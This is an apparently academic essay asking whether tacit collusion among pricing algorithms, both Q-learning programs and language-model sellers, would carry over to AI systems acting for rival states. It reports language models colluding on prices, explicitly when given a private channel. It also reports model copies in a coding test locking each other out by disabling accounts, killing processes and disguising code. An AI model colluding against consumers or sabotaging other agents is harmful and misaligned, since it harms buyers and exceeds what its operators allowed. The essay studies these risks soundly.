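# Whether Tacit Collusion Among Pricing Algorithms Carries Over to Rivalry Between States

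## Tacit collusion, the security dilemma and the argument that links them

Tacit collusion is the economists' term for rival sellers keeping their prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The idea is decades old, but it drew new attention from 2020 on, when economists showed that pricing programs that learn only from their own past profits often arrive at high prices too, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts. AI systems have meanwhile entered other kinds of rivalry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, reports that some already recommend actions to commanders in battle. This raises the question of whether AI systems acting for hostile states would learn to hold back as the pricing programs do. The comparison has a precedent, since scholars of international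 politics borrowed from the theory of cartels long before these programs existed.

### One game for sellers and states

Take two sellers of the same good, each with a cost of $20 a unit. At a price of p dollars customers buy 100 − p units a month, all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices match. A single owner of both shops would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600, which is the most this market can yield. That is the monopoly price. If both sellers charge $60, each makes $800. But either could drop to $59, take every customer and make $1,599. The other would then have reason to go to $58, and the undercutting could continue until the price reaches $20, the competitive price, where neither makes any profit above cost. (If the two goods differ a little, as they do in much of the research on pricing programs, the competitive price lies somewhat above cost. It is the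 price at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone.)

States face a similar choice when they decide whether to arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a founding essay on the subject, reprints part of a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, though it would still be better off than if Russia alone had built. The writer therefore favoured building. He left out the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

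Game theorists label the four outcomes with letters. Here, restraint means cooperating in either setting, whether by not undercutting, not arming further or not attacking. Defection means departing from restraint in a way that brings an immediate gain.

| Payoff | What happens | Two sellers | Two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | I defect alone | I undercut and take the whole market: $1,599 | I arm and my rival does not |
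| R | Both keep to restraint | Both charge $60: $800 each | Neither arms further |
| P | Both defect | Both charge $20: nothing | Both arm, at great cost, and neither gains |
| S | I keep to restraint alone | I have no customers: nothing | I face an armed rival unprepared |

When T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. If both stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by informing, because T > R and P > S. But if both inform, both get P, which is worse for each of them than R. The sellers are a borderline case because their P and S are both zero, so P is not greater than S.

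Other orderings give games that look like the prisoner's dilemma from outside but work differently. In Stag Hunt, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, while a hunter who chases a passing rabbit gets a small meal and lets the stag escape. The order is R > T > P > S. Nobody is tempted to exploit the others, and a hunter leaves his post only because he doubts that they will stay at theirs. In Deadlock at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint (P > R), so the two have nothing to cooperate about. Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the opening essay of a 1985 collection on cooperation between states, gives the example of two superpowers that would both rather race than accept arms control. He repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect Deadlock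 before puzzling over why the parties missed a common interest. The warning applies to any race that one side expects to win, because that side may well prefer the race to a freeze.

### Why repetition can sustain restraint

The prisoner's dilemma ends in mutual defection when it is played once, but sellers compete repeatedly. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, explains how this repetition can keep prices high without a cartel. In explicit collusion, firms talk to each other and agree on a price, whereas in tacit collusion they keep prices high because each expects that undercutting would set off retaliation. The result of tacit collusion can look just like a cartel's, but many jurisdictions forbid only overt agreements. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria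 and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) identifies this gap as a serious difficulty for regulators once programs set the prices.

The simplest form of retaliation is a trigger strategy: keep to restraint until someone defects, and punish from then on. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the punishment is to defect forever. Whether the threat works depends on how much a player cares about the future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A player who keeps to restraint against a trigger strategy receives

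R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects receives T once and P in every later period:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a defector gains today. With the common textbook values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player with a discount factor of 0.6 gets 7.5 from restraint and 6.5 from defecting, so it holds back. At 0.4, restraint yields 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the player defects.

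For the two sellers the threshold is again one half, since T is practically $1,600, R is $800 and P is zero. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same threshold for any two firms with identical goods and costs. With n firms it rises to 1 − 1/n, because each firm gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and can take more from the others by undercutting. At a discount factor of 0.6, two firms could hold the monopoly price but three could not. Ivaldi and colleagues also express the condition in terms of interest rates, and find that two firms can collude as long as the rate per period is below 100 percent. Sellers who reset prices every month would meet that condition in almost any economy, so if tacit collusion is far from universal, something other than impatience must usually prevent it.

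One such obstacle is that the punishment has to hurt the defector enough to deter defection and still be worth carrying out once the defection has happened. A return to the competitive price easily meets the second requirement, since no seller gains by charging more while the other charges $20. Harsher punishments, such as selling below cost for a while, also hurt the punisher, so they are credible only if some later reward follows. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) notes, in defining punishment schemes for repeated games, that when players observe each other poorly, a price war may start even though nobody has cheated.

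The condition on the discount factor establishes only when restraint is possible. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory has little to offer on which equilibrium an industry will reach. Pricing programs are of interest beyond the study of prices because they seem to reach the restrained outcome without being told to.

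The same fraction also distinguishes the three games. In a prisoner's dilemma it lies between 0 and 1, so players who are patient enough can sustain restraint. In Stag Hunt T is smaller than R, so the fraction is negative and a player of any patience will hold back if the other does. The players therefore need reassurance rather than the threat of punishment. In Deadlock, with T > P > R, the fraction exceeds 1, and no amount of patience helps. A theory of restraint through punishment therefore applies to the prisoner's dilemma, and it helps to know which game two states are in before applying the theory to them.

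Repetition does not favour restraint in every game. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the worst outcome for both is that neither swerves, so T > R > S > P. Oye points out that repetition may make things worse here, because each driver can refuse to swerve today to build a reputation that will make the other swerve tomorrow. A credible promise to reciprocate can offset this.

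### The security dilemma

The sellers undercut because they want money. States may arm for gain as well, but they may also arm out of fear. The literature on war calls this second case the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make another less safe, so that both arm or strike though neither wanted to. John Herz introduced the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they acquire power. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst in turn, which creates what Herz called a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

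Jervis gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any fleet of that size could also seize colonies and cut off trade, and the Germans knew that Britain could threaten theirs in any quarrel. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British saw a weapon aimed at them. Jervis calls this view half correct, since the German navy was indeed directed against Britain, but the British often overlooked the threat that their own fleet posed.

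Jervis lists several things that make cooperation more likely, including larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, and a worse outcome when both defect. Each of these lowers the threshold (T − R)/(T − P). But he gives most weight to how badly a state fares when it is exploited, and that payoff, S, does not appear in the formula. This is because the formula assumes a rival who is certain to follow the trigger strategy, and a state facing such a rival never receives S.

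S matters again once a government is unsure how its rival will act. Suppose the government assigns probability q to its rival following the trigger strategy, and otherwise expects the rival to arm whatever happens. T, R and P remain 5, 3 and 1, with δ = 0.8 and S = 0. If the rival follows the trigger strategy, restraint yields 15 and defection 9, a difference of 6. If the rival arms regardless, opening with restraint lowers the government's payoff by P − S, here 1. Restraint is the better choice when 6q ≥ 1 − q, so a one-in-seven chance that the rival will reciprocate is enough. If S is instead −20, to represent a grave military defeat, the condition becomes 6q ≥ 21(1 − q). The government then needs to be about 78 percent sure that its rival will reciprocate, although its patience and its temptation to defect have not changed.

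For the sellers, P − S is zero. A seller that trusts the wrong competitor loses a month's customers, but it would have made no profit that month in a price war either, so it risks little by trusting. A state that trusts the wrong rival can lose its sovereignty, which Jervis calls the ultimate cost. Officials in the same government may also disagree about how bad S is. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. Both camps could have accepted the same theory of repeated games and still drawn opposite conclusions about building the bomb.

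### From cartels to great powers

Kenneth Waltz based his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) partly on a comparison with markets. He argued that states in a world without government resemble firms in a market without a planner, and that the few great powers resemble the few large firms of an oligopoly. The number of large players matters in both cases because a small group will watch and respond to one another in a way that a large group cannot.

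The borrowing became more technical in the following decade. Oye says that he and the other contributors to the 1985 collection took their framework from elementary game theory and microeconomics so that they could study arms races and trade wars with the same tools. He cites both game theorists and oligopoly theorists for the claim that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. He also cites a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin on what patient players can sustain in repeated games. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the same two authors in their report on cartels eighteen years later, so the two fields share theoretical sources as well as a metaphor.

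In *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), which closed the collection, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane named four factors that help the prospect of future dealings restrain present conduct: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what the others have done, and quick feedback when the others change course. Economists who study cartels look for much the same things. Ivaldi and colleagues list frequent interaction and market transparency among the conditions that favour collusion, and fluctuating demand and rapid innovation among those that hinder it.

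Two of the four factors directly affect the calculation above. A long horizon raises δ, which reflects both impatience and the chance that the game will continue. If a leader weights next year at 0.9 but sees only an even chance that the rivalry will still have its present form by then, the effective discount factor is 0.45, below the threshold of one half. Oye adds that leaders in their last term probably discount the future more than those who hope for re-election. If both sides know which round will be the last, the argument for restraint fails, because nothing deters defection in the final round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Governments seldom know which round will be the last, but firms or states that believe they are racing toward a finish line may think they know.

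Regular stakes matter because a single large temptation can break a restraint that survived many small ones. If T jumps from 5 to 11 for one period and everything else stays the same, a defector gains 8 at once and loses 2 in each later period, so the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Firms pricing petrol or groceries rarely face such a temptation, but states might after an unexpected technical breakthrough in security. Oye makes a related distinction within military affairs between yearly decisions about defence budgets, which resemble a repeated game, and a surprise attack under conditions that favour the attacker, which is closer to a game played once.

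The other two factors, information and feedback, determine whether retaliation can reach the right target in time. James Fearon recounts this history in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). By then, the repeated prisoner's dilemma had long been a standard way of thinking about cooperation between states. Its familiarity made it easy to forget that it came from work on price wars between firms, which usually cannot destroy each other by force.

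### The transfer argument

The new element is the AI delegate, an AI system that chooses moves for a state or firm and faithfully pursues its principal's aims. Faithfulness is an assumption, and it sets aside the separate danger of a system that pursues its own aims. It does not guarantee peace because, as Hammond and colleagues stress, AI agents that are each aligned with a different actor can still come into conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Two perfectly obedient delegates inherit their principals' payoffs and impatience.

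The argument that such delegates would settle into mutual restraint has four premises:

1. Pricing algorithms reach restraint unaided, without instructions to collude and without communicating.
2. They do so because defection is punished.
3. Security rivalry allows the same punishment.
4. AI delegates would respond to that punishment as the pricing algorithms do.

If all four hold, AI delegates of rival states, or of firms in a strategic race, should come to restrain each other in the same way.

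The first premise has the most support, from both simulations and real markets, though the programs do not succeed every time. The second is disputed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that learned punishments made a one-period undercut unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* casts doubt on the interpretation of earlier results as punishment.

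That dispute matters because the argument needs the second premise to apply outside markets. If punishment keeps prices up, it does so through the payoffs, so something similar should appear in any rivalry with suitable payoffs and patient enough players, whatever they are competing over. If prices instead stay high because of a quirk in how two programs learn side by side, the quirk might still appear between military systems, but only if they learned in the same way. Hostile states are unlikely to train their systems together.

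The third premise combines several claims. The payoffs must form a prisoner's dilemma, and the victim of a defection must notice it, still be able to retaliate, and react fast enough to matter but not so fast that it answers a false alarm. The fourth premise is about the delegates themselves. A program that has adjusted its prices over many thousands of rounds has been punished repeatedly, but no military system will go through thousands of real wars. It would have to learn restraint from simulations or the written record, or reason its way there.

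Even if the argument succeeds, collusion that is harmful in a market may be desirable between states. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as sustaining payoffs above the competitive level at the expense of a third party, who ends up worse off than under competition. In a market, the third party is the consumer. Between states, the people outside the bargain are often those who would have paid for the arms or died in the war, and restraint may spare them. It does not always do so, since two great powers can keep the peace with each other by letting each other dominate smaller neighbours. Still, the difference is enough to reverse the practical advice. The paper's remedy is to detect and dismantle the threat of retaliation that sustains high prices, but a government that hoped for restraint between military systems would want to keep the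 threat of retaliation intact.

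## How pricing algorithms come to charge high prices

Most of the evidence that pricing programs come to charge high prices on their own is based on one simulation, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues described in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Researchers have since rerun it, altered it and replaced its simple programs with language models, usually keeping the same simulated market.

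### The standard experiment

Two sellers offer slightly different goods, each at a cost of 1 per unit, and post their prices at the same moment in every period. The first seller's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

Here 2 stands for the quality of the goods, 0.25 for how much they differ, and the final 1 for the option of buying neither. A seller that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93.

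The formula also yields the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.337 a period (R). If both charge the competitive price, each earns 0.223 (P). A seller who drops to about 1.66 while the other stays at the monopoly price earns 0.412 (T), and the other earns 0.200 (S). The threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is about 0.4. The programs' discount factor of 0.95 is well above it, so restraint is possible.

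Each program chooses from a grid of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and it remembers only what both sellers charged in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, 3,375 cells in all. The cell Q(s, a) holds its running estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. This is Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that dates from 1989. After every period the program corrects one cell:

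new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

The bracket contains the profit just earned, π, plus the discounted value of the price with the highest estimate in the new situation s′. The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the bracket. Suppose a cell holds 6.0, the period's profit is 0.32, and the highest entry in the next row is 6.4. The bracket is then 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.4, and the cell rises to 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.4 = 6.06.

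The last term in the bracket adds the later consequences of a price to its estimate. An undercut raises π at once, but if the rival tends to respond with a low price of its own, the undercut leads to rows with low entries, and the estimate for undercutting falls. Nobody has to program this in, and the table contains no concept of a rival or an agreement.

To fill the table, the program must try prices that look bad. At first it picks prices at random, and the share of random picks falls as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods. With the β that Calvano and colleagues use for most of their analysis, about two thirds of choices are still random after 100,000 periods and fewer than 2 percent after a million. They treat learning as finished when each program's preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average.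 At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, though prices begin to rise much earlier.

### Where prices settle

Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture. It averaged 85 percent over 1,000 sessions. The current replication, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, covers 1,024 pairs and finds an average price of about 1.775, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The two results are similar because profit changes very little near the monopoly price, so two sellers who both charge 1.775 have a profit gain of about 86 percent.

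Outcomes varied a good deal around the average. In just over a quarter of the original sessions, both programs settled on the same constant price. In more than a third, they held constant but different prices, and in the rest they cycled through two or more prices. Which pattern a pair reached depended on chance events earlier in its session.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high prices were just a result of poor learning by removing the conditions that collusion needs. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to an undercut, priced close to the competitive level. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 16 percent, of which the coarse price grid alone could account for 12 percentage points. At still lower discount factors the gain rose slightly, contrary to theory, which they attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning. So the programs can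 learn to compete when competing is the only sensible course.

Restraint weakened but persisted as the market became more complicated. The profit gain was 64 percent with three sellers, 56 percent with four, and 76 percent when one seller's costs were half the other's. Random entry and exit by a competitor reduced it most, to below 60 percent. In the replication, increasing the number of available prices from 15 to 200 while holding the amount of training fixed reduced the price index from 0.64 to 0.23. Prices stayed above the competitive level, but much of the size of the original result depends on giving the programs few prices to choose from.

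### The forced undercut

High prices alone do not show why neither seller cuts its price, so Calvano and colleagues ran a test after two pricing programs had finished learning. For one period, they forced one program to charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. They then let both programs follow what they had learned.

The rival cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. The program that had undercut also kept its price low, although its rival's last price had been high, which suggests that its table already reflected the coming response. Both prices usually returned to their earlier levels over five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and it reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average.

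Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by forgiveness. They point out that after small undercuts, both prices fell further than the original cut, which would not happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. The punishments were also harsher where the profit gain was higher. They explain that punishment was never permanent because programs that experiment will sooner or later undercut by chance, and a pair that never ended its punishments would be stuck at low prices. On this reading, the programs had learned a mild trigger strategy by themselves, though later audits of the same test dispute it.

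### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations began using pricing software on a large scale in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) was the first empirical study of how such software affects competition. Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, so the researchers had detailed data and the software had access to all competitors' prices.

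The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt changes in four habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to crude oil prices, and how it reacted to local weather. They classed a station as an adopter if the sharpest breaks in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. Two of the researchers describe this method in a summary with the same title as the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when software suppliers were advertising the new tools.

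Simply comparing stations that adopted algorithmic pricing with those that didn't would be misleading, because a station might adopt it for reasons that also affect its profits. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters, which may subsidise new technology for reasons that have little to do with any one station.

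Estimated this way, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without a local competitor, which should also have gained if the software had merely forecast demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where all of them had adopted, compared with markets where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower figures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. That paper found increases of 9 percent for stations with competitors and 28 percent for pairs that had both adopted, with no change where only one had.

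After every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to cut its price immediately when a competitor did, while its response to price rises did not change. This is consistent with both a punishment strategy and simple price matching. Nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. Clark and Ershov warn that a single supplier drawing data from all its clients could coordinate them. Hostile states are very unlikely to share such a supplier, so an effect that came from one would not carry over to them.

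### Language models as sellers

A Q-learning program needs long and costly training before it is useful, so it is a doubtful guide to what firms will deploy. A large language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, can start setting prices at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first study to put such models into the Calvano market, with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 as the sellers.

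Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each model received its cost, data on prices, sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They did not disclose the demand formula, mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions over 21 runs each. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

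A shopkeeper could write either sentence without thinking of collusion, yet both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first version, with some above the monopoly price and profits close to the monopoly maximum.

Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the models' notes. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those leaned toward avoiding one. These were too few to explain much by themselves, so the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set prices again. The new prices were substantially higher. This shows that concern about retaliation in the notes can raise a model's price, but not how much it contributes to ordinary prices. In February 2026 they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model,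 and prices again rose above the competitive level.

These models' caution about price wars came from general training, not from practice against each other, so they are a closer parallel to a military AI delegate than Q-learning programs are.

Two copies of one model are a special case, since rival firms often buy models from different suppliers and rival states almost certainly would. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, October 2026) tests mixtures of models. Four sellers compete in a larger version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models are the cheapest that Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek offer, with step-by-step reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee ran eleven combinations 20 times each, with 200 periods per run. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the combinations.

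| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

GPT's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because competition was fierce. The profit figure alone would not have shown this. The same caution applies to claims that a group of AI systems has "cooperated" when they rest on a single high score.

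Starting prices explain much of the later pricing. In every run, every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped changing, so markets that started with high prices tended to settle at high prices. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices settled at 3.00, which was so high that each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

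The frozen markets cast doubt on the idea that retaliation keeps prices up. Gemini and Claude sellers answered about half of all new undercuts with a cut of their own in the first 30 periods, but only about a fifth afterwards. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the price stayed high even though the DeepSeek sellers settled about 0.06 below the Gemini sellers and kept a larger share of the profit for the remaining periods.

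When Lee pooled all the combinations, mixing different models in a market made no significant difference to collusion. But the market with one model of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average market of identical models, and half of its runs ended with prices near the competitive level. Lee used one set of instructions and the weakest models on sale, and had no markets with only two sellers, so the ranking of the models may not hold. Fish and colleagues tested two sellers with different instructions, and both still charged high prices. The mixed markets make it hard to argue that language models show restraint in general. Their restraint depends on which models they compete with, and a government could not choose the model its rival uses.

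Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a looser version of the pricing game with three to eight of the company's own models. When the models had a private channel, they colluded explicitly, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic gives few details of the design, so the result broadens the evidence but adds little precision. The paper also mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the models could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all worse off.

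### What these markets have in common

In each of these settings the sellers could see what the others charged, so a rival could not undercut them secretly. The Q-learning programs received both exact prices, the language models read them from a table or a listings board, and German law made the petrol stations' prices public.

A seller also had little to lose in any one period. In the two-seller market, a seller that charged the monopoly price and was undercut earned 0.200 that period, a tenth less than the 0.223 it would have earned under full competition. It earned 0.137 less than if both sellers had kept the monopoly price, a loss of about 2 percent of the discounted value of all its future monopoly profits. It could always respond in a later period.

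No firm in these experiments could put a rival out of business either. The lowest price on the Calvano grid is 1.43 and a unit costs 1, so neither program can make the other lose money. The language models could price below cost, and prices in a few markets with GPT sellers fell below it, but no firm ever had to leave the game. A real petrol station can go bankrupt, but a neighbour undercutting it for an afternoon is unlikely to be the cause.

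A separate test by Anthropic gives some idea of what models do without that protection. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to convert a shared program into a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. They had enough control over the machine to shut one another out. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their code as a rival's. With two of the older models, most runs ended in a lockout or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the others and then reversed it. The test also differed from the pricing game in its payoffs. Only one language could win, so the copies had less to gain from mutual restraint than two sellers do, and in that respect their situation was closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's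 dilemma.

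## Whether the high prices are held up by retaliation

When researchers in the Calvano experiment forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and the first program ended up with less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged. Later researchers have reproduced this pattern, and the remaining dispute is about why the programs keep their prices high.

One explanation for the high prices is deterrence. Each program has learned to answer undercutting with low prices, and each keeps its own price high because undercutting would lose more money than it brings in. The other explanation is that the two programs settled into a pattern while learning together, and stay in it because neither has learned what it could gain by leaving. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls the collusion genuine when retaliation sustains the prices, and spurious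 when the programs are simply missing opportunities to earn more. Customers pay the same in both cases, and the ordinary price record could look the same too. The difference shows when somebody replaces one of the programs, or when one of them faces a rival that can plan.

### Five tests on frozen programs

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million periods each in the Calvano market. They then switched off learning and random experimentation. This left each program as a fixed table with one price for each of the 225 possible situations, so the researchers could work out exactly what it would do in any of them. They first repeated the forced undercut. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.30 on average, and in 98 percent of pairs both prices returned to their earlier pattern, usually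 within about five periods.

Next they forced one program to raise its price from about 1.78 to the monopoly price of about 1.93. A price rise doesn't harm the rival, because it sends customers its way. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival responded much as it did to an undercut, cutting its price to about 1.51 before both prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already observed price wars after price rises. They also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse for both sellers than ordinary competition, and then punish departures from those too.

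This finding does not by itself refute deterrence. Calvano and colleagues reply that a trigger strategy may punish any departure from the expected price, including a price rise, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this. But Calvano and colleagues also call it puzzling that programs would learn to do this by trial and error, because the programs have no analytical grasp of the game and benefit when a rival raises its price.

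Another test paired the programs with an opponent that used a trigger strategy with permanent punishment. The researchers started both sides at the cooperative price, so a program only had to keep its price unchanged to continue cooperating. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77 percent) undercut this opponent within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The researchers also tested the programs against a wider set of nine scripted opponents, using a price index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.155 against these opponents, compared with 0.67 when the same programs played their own partners.

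The programs had a memory of one period and could no longer learn, so they could not discover that this opponent would punish them. The test therefore shows little about how a program would respond to a threat it had experienced. It does show that most of them had not learned a general rule of holding back as long as the other side does.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each program's reactions with the best reply to the rival's last price, meaning the price that would earn the most in the current period. In this market the best reply rises with the rival's price. The rank correlation between the programs' reactions and the best replies averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84, where 1 means two quantities always rise together and 0 means they are unrelated. This is the weakest of the five tests, because a program that punished every departure from an expected price would not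 follow the best replies either.

The fourth test concerns the recovery after an undercut, which had looked like forgiveness. Because both tables are fixed, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, and with only 225 situations, any sequence of prices must eventually repeat. In 914 pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle of prices, so these pairs will return there after an undercut, a price rise or any other change. Even tables filled with random numbers returned to their starting prices in 70 percent of trials, though they took 14 periods on average. The trained pairs returned in 99 percent of trials and took about five.

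Recovery is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme. It is not evidence against one either, since temporary punishment would also return prices to a high level from any starting point. Recovery also does not explain away the low prices along the way, which make a single undercut unprofitable.

In the last test, the researchers checked whether a table with 225 rows can hold a proper punishment rule by writing two by hand. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and stops as soon as the rival's price comes back up. The other never stops punishing, and uses its own last low price as the record that punishment has begun. Both worked as intended. When plotted, the handwritten tables show clean bands of high and low prices, while the learned ones show no clear pattern away from the usual prices. So the programs had room for a punishment rule,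 but training did not produce one of this kind.

### Undercuts that pay

Deterrence depends on what a defector can expect to gain. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm the original result for a single undercut. The undercutter gained 0.035 on average in the period of the undercut, then lost 0.208 in discounted profit as prices recovered. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92 percent.

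That calculation assumes that the undercutter goes straight back to its old table. A more capable seller would plan several moves ahead and take the partner's reactions into account. Because the partner's table is fixed, one can calculate the best possible plan exactly. Let s be the pair of prices from the last period and f(s) the price that the partner's table prescribes in that situation. The most that a seller can earn from there on is

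V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δV(p, f(s))].

The first term is this period's profit from charging p against the partner's price. The second is the discounted value of continuing from the next situation, which is defined by those two prices. Each of the 225 situations has its own equation, and a computer can solve them together.

An invented example shows how a plan can succeed where a single undercut fails. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and the partner answers any undercut with 1.54. Suppose also that the partner's table happens to prescribe 1.85 in one situation it rarely met in training, where it last charged 1.85 and the other seller charged 1.70. A seller that can steer the market into this situation can stay in it by charging 1.70 every period, earning about 0.38 a period instead of 0.32. If getting there takes three periods and reduces profit by 0.3, the later gains are worth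 about three times that loss.

In the actual pairs, the best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 94 percent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as they could against their partner, and this was true of both programs in only one pair.

These figures seem to contradict the original experiment, in which about half of the sessions ended with each program playing a best response to the other, and programs gave up only 0.2 percent of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute most of the gap to how the two studies define a deviation. As they read it, the original study tested whether a program could gain by changing one move along its usual path, not whether it could gain by following a different plan altogether. Training also matters. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from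 the best plan fell to 10.4 percent. This suggests that longer training removes some of the opportunities to gain by deviating, though five pairs is a small sample.

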